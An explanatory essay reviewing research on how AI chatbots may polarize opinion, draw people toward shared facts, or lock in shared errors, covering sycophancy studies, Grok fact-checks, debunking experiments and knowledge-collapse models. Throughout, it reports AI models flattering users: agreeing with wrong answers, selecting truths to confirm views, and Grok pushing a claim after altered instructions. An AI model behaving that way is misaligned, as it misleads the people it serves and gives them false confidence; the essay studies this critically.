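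The process would begin in preference training. People often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the tuned model agrees more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites several measurements of this effect. In one set of tests, a user's remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average (range 47% to 95%). Another team found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of medical and mathematical cases, though the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%.

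Those tests date from 2025 and used questions with known answers. They may be a poor guide to how a chatbot answers political questions, because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and a model could do one often and another rarely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four: agreeing with false statements, taking the user's side in a personal quarrel, supporting the user's political views, and failing to question how the user has framed a request for advice.

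Memory matters because a chatbot can't agree with a view it has no sign of. Companies are building products that learn much more about their users than a single question reveals. OpenAI's assistant "dots" keeps notes on its user's preferences and makes suggestions without being asked. It can also follow a news story and choose sources for the user, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. OpenAI says it doesn't use these notes to target ads, but the worry about fragmentation depends on whether they affect the answers. Google's AI Mode can draw on summaries of a user's email and photos if the user allows it, and Google has begun testing ads there, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*.

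The next step in the argument is that agreeable answers bring people back. Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that people who talked briefly with a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views. They also rated the chatbot's replies as better and were more willing to use it again. This is the most direct evidence for the commercial incentive, but what people say after a short conversation may differ from what they do over a year. Conlon and Schwardmann have also run an experiment on the demand for flattery.

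Finally, longer use produces more data. The user states more opinions, which the chatbot can store, and gives more ratings, which the company can use in training. If those ratings again favour agreement, the next model will be even more agreeable. To break this loop, the company has to intervene, which it can do at any point, for example by penalizing empty agreement during training.

Even if every step holds, the loop pulls people apart only when they start out with different views. If nearly everyone starts with the same misconception, a flattering chatbot would make them all surer of it and homogenize their views.

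### What flattery does to someone who reasons well

Formal work suggests that people who aren't gullible can fall for this too. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence, a person multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a voter is 60% sure that the tariffs destroyed more jobs than they created. Her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. She tells a chatbot her view, and the chatbot gives her a reason to believe it. She treats the reply as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, so her odds double to 3, or 75%. After five such replies, her odds are 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48, or about 98%. Her neighbour is only 40% sure of the same claim. He tells the chatbot that he doubts it, and the chatbot gives him reasons for doubt.

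| Agreeable replies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who leans toward the claim | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Neighbour who leans against it | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 50 | 71 | 85 | 92 | 96 |

Neither of them has learned anything. The chatbot would have agreed with the voter whether or not she was right, so the true likelihood ratio of each reply was 1, and she should still be 60% confident. She did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the replies depended on the facts rather than on what she had said.

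Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. In their model, a person picks a hypothesis in proportion to how strongly she believes it and tells the chatbot, which replies with an example that would be typical if that hypothesis were true. Because the chatbot bases its examples on her own beliefs, she sees them exactly as often as she already expected. So her belief after the reply, averaged over everything she might have said and heard, equals her belief before it.

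Suppose that the voter is 60% sure of the claim and that each example has a two-in-three chance of supporting the hypothesis she stated. She then has a 53% chance of hearing something that favours the claim, which takes her to 75%, and a 47% chance of hearing something against it, which takes her to 43%. The average is still 60%. If a million people start at 60% and keep talking to the chatbot for long enough, about 600,000 will become certain that the claim is true and 400,000 will become certain that it is false. The average belief won't have changed, but people's beliefs will be as far apart as they can be.

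Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how sure they were of it. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits the guess, but a lot from 2-8-14, which follows the rule and shows that the guess is wrong.

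When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. With the ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions about which sequences to show, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5 points. These results were close to those of a version told to confirm every guess (8.4%, with confidence up by 9.5 points).

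More people found the rule with a chatbot told to praise them enthusiastically (11.8%) than with the ordinary one. This fits the theory that the harm comes from the choice of examples. If so, a company could make its chatbot sound less gushing without fixing the problem. However, people did not find the rule significantly more often with deliberately disconfirming examples than with confirming ones. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle in which nobody had a prior opinion to defend, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political beliefs might be harder or easier to shift.

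In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether it would help to make chatbots stick to the facts or to warn users, two obvious remedies. They had in mind people such as Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking with a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, but their model applies to any belief that is either true or false.

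Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. If she takes the replies at face value, each one multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction it supports, so she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood after twelve more replies for it than against it. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral.

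Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became more common as the share of sycophantic replies rose. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood and half sure of the truth. All of them had started with the same belief and reasoned in the same way, and which side they ended on depended on their first few random remarks.

Limiting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not end them, because it could still select which truths to mention. Warning users also helped. A user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her can estimate how often it does so and discount its replies. Even correct discounting leaves room for error. If half the replies are flattery and the rest are honest evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, an agreeable reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and five of them should take the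 voter in the earlier example from 60% to 82%. In the simulations, warned users could detect heavy flattery, so they were most at risk from a moderately sycophantic chatbot. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, a flattering chatbot limited to true statements misled warned users more often than one that invented things, presumably because selected truths are harder to recognize as flattery.

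Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well real people could resist a flattering chatbot. That holds only for people who trust the chatbot as much as the reasoner does, because people who distrust it will change their views less. AP-NORC found that few Americans put much trust in what chatbots tell them about the government. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real voter hears from friends, reads the news and sees prices in shops. The models show that flattery can divide careful people who rely on a chatbot alone, but they don't show how many people do rely on one alone.

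### Rival chatbots and cheap persuasion

People could also divide by choosing different chatbots, even if no chatbot flattered its users. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to tune a version of GPT-3 to give right-wing answers, which showed that a political movement could cheaply adapt an existing model. If each party's supporters settled on a chatbot tuned to their views, each party would get its own answer, much as in the earlier example.

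Such a movement would have difficulty attracting users. People use chatbots for homework, recipes and computer code as well as politics, so a partisan chatbot has to be about as good as ChatGPT at all of these. The number of partisan chatbots will therefore probably grow faster than their audience, unless a large company offers one.

Politicians might have their own reasons to want a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for whichever of two policies it prefers. Its preference depends on circumstances that change randomly each period. The elite can pay to change the share of the public that supports each policy, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. AI's only effect in the model is to lower this cost.

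The main result is that a single elite either leaves public opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper. An even split makes it easier for the elite to change policy later. Suppose 80% of the public supports the policy that the elite wants today. If circumstances change and the elite wants the opposite policy, it will have to shift 30% of the public to get a majority. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, moving people in two steps of 15 points costs half as much as moving them all at once, so it can make sense to start while the elite still agrees with the majority.

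Competition can reverse this. Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first. The rival can easily win over an evenly split public, so the elite in power may prefer a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival at least what the policy is worth. Suppose the policy is worth 1 and persuasion costs 25 times the square of the share of the public moved. A 70% majority is then safe, because moving 20% of the public costs exactly 1. If AI reduces the multiplier from 25 to 4, only unanimity is safe, and below 4 no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, two elites with very cheap persuasion again push the public toward an even split.

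This is a theory of what elites would want, and it isn't tested against data on their behavior. It depends on their preferred policy changing unpredictably, but parties hold many of their positions for decades. Kunievsky also defines polarization as an even split on a single question. People can split 50–50 over a tax while agreeing on every fact about it and without much dislike between the two sides, so the model supports the prediction of a divided public better than that of separate realities.

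### Whether flattery would pay

The main objection to this argument is that people may want accurate answers more than flattering ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract, a medicine or a piece of code can lose money or be harmed if it agrees with her when she is wrong, and she will then switch to a competitor. Businesses, which pay for much of the industry's work, have even less use for flattery. On this view, competition discourages sycophancy, and advertising is too small a share of revenue to change that.

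OpenAI's experience in April 2025 supports both sides. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised users so extravagantly that they posted examples to mock it, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the new version before release had seemed to like it. Public embarrassment corrected the error, but the flattery was blatant enough for anyone to notice, and the ordinary measures of what users want had favored it.

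Companies lose business mainly over errors that customers can see. Customers easily notice code that doesn't run or a wrong registration deadline. A one-sided account of what the tariffs did to employment is much harder to catch, especially if every statement in it is true. The factual flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' simulations never makes an error that a fact-checker could report. A company could therefore make its AI more accurate on everything customers check and still leave them further apart on politics.

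Wanting accuracy may not protect users either, because they judge accuracy partly by whether they agree. Batista and Griffiths summarize a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, in which people trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated them as less biased. If the same is true of politics, a voter looking for the most objective chatbot could choose the one that flatters her. However, Princeton CITP's preliminary audit found only a small tilt toward the user's own party in ChatGPT's answers, much less than the wholesale agreement assumed in these theoretical models.

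## The case that AI draws people toward shared facts

Dylan Matthews, the philosopher Dan Williams and the Vox journalist Eric Levitz argued in early 2026 that AI chatbots will give people with different politics much the same account of events, including things they don't want to hear. They think this account will usually be close to what experts believe.

Matthews begins with a dispute on X about whether Renee Good had been trying to run over the immigration agent who shot and killed her in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which replied that she had not and that the agent had no justification for using lethal force. Elon Musk's company makes Grok, and many of the people following the argument were conservatives who wanted the opposite answer. According to Matthews, Claude, GPT and Gemini models answer the same questions in much the same way, with perhaps a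 few more caveats.

### Converging and diverging media

Matthews calls a medium "diverging" if its spread pushes people's pictures of reality apart, and "converging" if it draws them together. His classic example of a diverging medium is the printing press. When scribes copied books by hand, a scholar could rarely put several texts side by side. Print made comparison easy, and the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argues that this made contradictions between texts more visible. Print also helped Protestants spread their ideas much further than earlier heretics had managed.

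Matthews counts social media as diverging and network television as converging. He groups language models with television because they behave basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. Some expert users customize their chatbots heavily, but he thinks plain questions with little context will matter more to public opinion. He cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for something rather than getting a task done.

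The argument also needs a reason to expect the shared answers to be true. Williams offers one in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). He writes that social media "democratised" information, while language models "technocratise" it. In a passage that Chris Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he explains that "they shift influence back towards expert opinion". According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists less through fake news than by exposing voters to common views that elites had kept out of the press. If he is right, chatbots should weaken populists simply by giving those views less prominence, even if they never correct a fake story.

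Williams compares chatbots with the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for anyone to understand at first hand, so he wanted specialists to gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to officials and citizens. Hvylya reports that Williams thinks Silicon Valley is now building something similar for profit. But the comparison is incomplete, because Lippmann's bureaus were meant to collect new facts, whereas chatbots mostly summarize what reporters, statisticians and scientists have already collected. If those people lose their readers or funding to chatbots, the summaries will get worse.

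Levitz reaches a similar conclusion in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). He argues that AI may partly undo the effects of social media by giving credentialed experts more influence. (John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* supports the same view with a simulation based on a large US election survey.)

### What has to be true

The argument depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true: that models trained on similar text give similar answers, that paying customers want accuracy, that the public blames AI companies for false answers, and that AI can patiently pass on expert opinion without making people feel talked down to.

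Matthews attributes Grok's replies about the shooting to the similar training that AI models receive, and he considers it unlikely that two models will disagree deeply about what a picture shows. But a company can override what its model learned. In May 2025 Grok began to post unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted. His company blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to the news agency AFP. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that AI assistants can give biased answers after people change their instructions. People noticed this change because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If a company altered only the answers to questions about South Africa, people might not notice for much longer.

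Williams and Levitz argue that AI companies compete on accuracy, while social media companies compete for attention. Advertising in chatbots weakens that contrast, and customers mainly punish errors they can see. The argument therefore works only if accuracy carries over from subjects where customers check the answers to subjects where they don't. It may carry over to some extent, because a law firm and a voter can use the same underlying model, and a company that trains it to weigh evidence carefully for the law firm doesn't have to train it again for the voter. But the company can still give its consumer product different instructions and a more flattering manner.

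Blame matters because a chatbot's maker can't hold someone else responsible for its answers, as a social media company can when a user posts a lie. Matthews thinks companies are already training chatbots to be less sycophantic because they might have to pay large sums to people harmed by sycophancy. Fear of blame may not protect users evenly, though. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to questions about conspiracy theories and found their safeguards very selective. Companies seemed to concentrate on keeping their products from appearing racist, and on theories about national traumas, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, or well-established political issues. A company trying to avoid scandal would behave this way, and would have little reason to worry about an obscure falsehood.

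The claim about tone depends on a theory of why people reject experts. Accepting correction from someone who seems to look down on you is humiliating, so people may resist an expert's conclusion to keep their dignity. Williams, quoted by Hvylya, thinks a chatbot can deliver the same conclusion "without such status threats". A chatbot also doesn't get tired of answering the same objection.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

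The best evidence from everyday use comes from X, where anyone can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all such English-language requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account on X. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most of the requests were about politics, economics or current events.

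Republicans and Democrats both used the bots, but people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. This choice can matter because the two bots often disagreed. When both had rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called the post true and the other called it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements. The bots' answers were a good deal less uniform than Matthews's example suggests.

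Some of this disagreement probably arises because the posts are hard to rate. Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, while Grok's replies on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. Versions of Grok available to software developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and their rate did not differ significantly from the rate among the fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that a revision from September 2026 used 188 posts and found an even smaller gap, with Grok-3 agreeing with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreeing with one another 59.3% of the time.

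Wack and Warren also collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. For a sample of 600, they asked Perplexity's model about the same posts. Among posts that Perplexity could resolve, its verdict matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures are much higher than the 52.6% in the earlier study, probably in part because they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the claims that Grok called mixed, and rated 100 of them accurate. The two models usually agree when Grok gives a clear answer, but often disagree about whether a partly true post counts as true.

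People can also disagree about facts because some of them doubt true claims. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's data on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Human systems seldom confirm that a post is true. Only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 professional fact-checking organizations were "true". X's Community Notes system lets volunteers write notes and rate one another's, but it never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. Grok was also faster, typically replying 59 seconds after the question, while the typical displayed note appeared more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok about the post.

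The weakness of these figures is that they rely on Grok to judge what is true, and its answers often gave readers little help in checking. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Breaking news is a particular problem because models have no established record to learn from yet. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by disinformation researchers at DFRLab, describes inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok during the fighting. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting neutrally worded questions to Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own findings. Some models wrongly identified footage as coming from Iran or Israel, AI-generated political banners as real, and a fake council poster as official.

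Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to learn whether people believe these fact-checks. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew which chatbot had written the answer, their reactions depended on their party if it was Grok, though not if it was Perplexity. The same answer can therefore produce partisan disagreement if people already think the chatbot favors one side.

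Grok may also be displacing the volunteers. Two other researchers, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, Community Notes had significantly fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected, the news site Indicator reports. A comparison with a projection cannot prove that Grok caused the shortfall. If it did, X has replaced a slow process that needs agreement among users who usually disagree with a fast one that a single company controls.

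### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The persuasion experiments that Levitz and others cite began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

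Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average. The drop was still present two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary for journalists.

A 20% fall would take a person who is 80% sure down to 64%. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* points out that most participants therefore still believed their theory afterward. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told the magazine that the psychological needs that draw people to such theories remain.

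In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The average effect was still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

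Later studies have extended the method to harder cases. The ADL, a US organization that fights antisemitism, published an experiment on 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief, and people who had started with an unfavorable view of Jews came to view them more favorably.

Another experiment tested a chatbot on conspiracy theories about very recent events, for which a model has few ready rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the original researchers and others recruited 1,514 people who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation of about seven minutes with a Gemini model lowered confidence in the theories by around seven points out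 of 100, relative to a control group that had discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot was roughly five to seven times as effective as a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information. When little was known about an event, the chatbot mostly warned people against jumping to conclusions.

After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of expecting a cover-up. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

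These studies offer a partial test of the claim about tone. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversation in eight ways, and its abstract reports that the effect survived most of the changes. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, suggests that the conversations worked even on participants who thought they were talking to a human. The AI was equally patient whether people thought it was a human or a machine, so patience and courtesy may still help. Its main advantage may be that few people can recall the relevant evidence on any conspiracy theory a stranger brings up.

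### The chatbots were told to argue

The researchers had instructed these chatbots to challenge people's beliefs. The ADL study used a model "prompted to debunk" the participant's theory, and in the Trump and Kirk experiments, researchers gave Gemini specific instructions on how to question both the theory and the reasoning behind it. A believer who asks an ordinary chatbot for more evidence that the moon landing was fake gives it no such instruction. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot mostly gave people examples that fitted their guess.

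*ChatGPT heeft verrassend veel invloed op je overtuigingen*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that in tests, popular chatbots usually acknowledged that conspiracy theories were unproven but often presented speculation alongside the facts as if both deserved equal weight. When asked about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, some speculated at length about the secret services or the Mafia. The article also describes experiments in which researchers adapted chatbots to promote conspiracy theories, and the chatbots persuaded people to believe them. The debunking studies therefore show that AI can change minds, but whether it moves people toward or away from the facts depends on what the company or the user tells it to do.

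The studies of debunking chatbots also relied on volunteers, and the researchers say that getting believers to talk to such a chatbot is the hard part. The data from X avoid this problem because users chose to ask, but they typically asked about something another person had posted, and it is easier to submit an opponent's claim to a fact-checker than one's own. Wack and Warren add that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and online information, predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

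### If the experts are wrong

Matthews, Williams and Levitz all have reservations. Matthews worries most about sycophancy. He suspects that chatbots encourage delusions only in a minority of users, after very long conversations, but admits the problem could be more common than he thinks. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to Hvylya. He also accepts that experts have biases, and that people's views may become less diverse if they get them from a few models. Levitz notes that the trust Americans placed in institutions during the network era helped their government wage a war based on lies.

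Advice about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows what Williams's concession could mean in practice. In February 2020 senior US health officials told the public not to buy masks, and in April they began recommending face coverings. A chatbot that conveyed expert opinion faithfully would have given the earlier advice to everyone who asked in March. Some of the people who pressed officials to change their minds did so on social media, where they could post without experts' approval.

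## The case that AI makes everyone wrong in the same way

Some researchers worry that a mistake people share through AI could last much longer than US health officials' early advice on masks, which the officials reversed within about two months. AI systems learn from the people they advise, so they could repeat a popular error to people who already believe it, and those people could take this as independent confirmation. And if people can get answers from AI, fewer of them may do the work that uncovers errors. These researchers accept that AI will draw people together, as Matthews and Williams expect, but doubt that it will draw them toward the truth.

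### How a belief can confirm itself

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out the first argument mathematically. Lock-in occurs when a belief is dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Their historical example is the belief that the sun goes around the earth.

The model has N members, one AI and N−1 people, who all estimate the same quantity, such as the number of jobs the tariffs created. In each round, every member gets a new, imprecise measurement. The people don't talk to one another. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its measurements with everyone's latest estimates.

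The trouble is that voters and the AI both count their own opinions twice when they combine these estimates. A voter treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it already includes what she believed earlier. The AI then treats her new estimate as fresh evidence, although that already includes the AI's earlier estimate. Qiu and colleagues think this happens in practice because developers train chatbots on people's preferences as if chatbots had not influenced those preferences, while users think of a chatbot as a neutral third party.

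Two numbers describe how much the members rely on one another. The weight that the AI gives to each person's belief is λ1, and the weight that each person gives to the AI's belief is λ2. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, 0.1 means counting it at a tenth, and 0 means ignoring it. If (N−1)λ1λ2 is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually. The group has no chance of converging on the truth if

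(N−1)λ1λ2 > 1.

Suppose the AI gives an estimate with a certain amount of confidence. Each person adopts a share λ2 of that confidence and passes a share λ1 of what they adopted back to the AI. With N−1 people, the AI gets back (N−1)λ1λ2 times its original confidence, all of it based on old evidence. If that multiple is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate and so matter less and less.

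With N = 101 there are 100 people, so the condition becomes 100λ1λ2 > 1, which holds whenever both weights are above 0.1. The table shows how much of the AI's original confidence comes back to it after five round trips.

| Weight on each side (λ1 = λ2) | 100λ1λ2 | Echo after five round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 times the original |
| 0.1 | 1 | equal to the original |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,024 times the original |

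Whether a real chatbot is above the lock-in threshold depends on how heavily its training weights users' opinions in total, which Qiu and colleagues don't estimate. A weight of 0.1 seems low, and a chatbot with 100 million users would appear to need far less, but they acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. If the AI divides a combined weight of 1 equally among its users, λ1 is 1/(N−1), the condition reduces to λ2 > 1, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence.

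The theorem establishes that the group will miss the exact value, but not by how much, so a "false" belief may be only slightly off. If each person's first measurement is typically off by 10 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 measurements is typically off by only about 1, and a group that locked onto that average would be fairly well informed. The result is more worrying when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction, because later evidence can no longer correct them.

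Qiu and colleagues argue that personalized chatbots would not solve the problem, since each user would be in a small echo chamber with her own chatbot. But their formula suggests that personalization could help. With one person and one chatbot, an echo chamber requires λ1λ2 to be above 1, where λ1 and λ2 are the weights they give each other's confidence. If the person gives the chatbot's confidence half weight, the chatbot would have to give the person's more than double weight. An extremely sycophantic chatbot might do that, but an ordinary one probably would not.

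### A simulation and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. Another copy of the model played an authority. The simulated people thought it was an expert, but it only summarized their own beliefs. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people and whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring.

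On every topic, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg simulation, people began in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Some opinions also became more hedged.

The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement without any new information. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the same language model played all of them. The move to 0.9 is also hard to explain with the mathematical model, in which a group should settle near the average of its early evidence. Bias in GPT-4.1 nano may have pushed the group to one side.

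Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used language models to list the concepts in the users' messages, then grouped similar ones. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn at random from it tended to be far apart. Their main test covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

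If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster after each update to a model, because developers train new versions on more recent human data. The first prediction held for conversations with GPT-4 but not for those with GPT-3.5, where diversity rose. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or learned to use chatbots for more things.

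The results fit the second prediction better. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three updates the researchers could test, although one alternative measure pointed upward after one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. For these users, all six measures of diversity were lower after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not one of them.

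Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped. Their method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly on the day of an update, but a new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides its training data. If it writes better code and worse poetry, people will bring it different questions. The logs also record what people wrote about rather than what they believed. If someone spends a month asking only about abortion law, her messages become less diverse by this measure, even if her opinion of abortion hasn't changed.

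### If people stop finding things out

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes a separate argument that accurate personal advice from AI could reduce what a society knows, even if the AI does not learn from its users' opinions.

They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort, but they make that effort for their own case. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own software to work. If she explains the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, most of the benefit goes to other people. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. In the basic model, AI gives advice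 about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of what everyone knows in common, so 1/X is the remaining uncertainty. If K is the public knowledge that people's efforts add in one period, and d is the uncertainty that change in the world adds, then

1/X (next period) = 1/(X + K) + d.

Suppose d is 1/8 and X and K are both 4. The stock then stays at 4, because 1/(4 + 4) + 1/8 = 1/4. If AI advice leads people to halve their effort, K falls to 2, and the stock drops to 3.4 in the next period and eventually to about 3.1. It would drop further still, because people gain less from understanding their own case when they have less general knowledge to apply to it, so they would cut their effort again. If they stopped making any effort, the stock would fall from 4 to 2.7, then to 2, then to 1.6, and continue toward zero.

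Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward, which economists call elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces society's general knowledge, but the decline stops at a lower level. If it is above 4, a society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy no amount is enough. Acemoglu and colleagues call this total loss knowledge collapse. They also find that, under fairly general conditions, people's welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls.

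People in this model all rely on the same public knowledge, so as it decays, their estimates of the general facts are all off by the same amount in the same direction. This happens without anyone persuading them of anything false. The advice they get about their own situations is accurate, but it helps them less and less.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. With a value of 4, halving the reward would cut effort to about a sixteenth. Such a strong response may be realistic for volunteers on a website, who can just stop. It is less realistic for doctors because, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out, medical schools require years of study whatever AI can do.

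The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, where questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi accept that this fits the theory but note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, in which case the knowledge still exists but outsiders can't see it. The argument would fail if many people used the time they save to work on harder problems and published what they learned.

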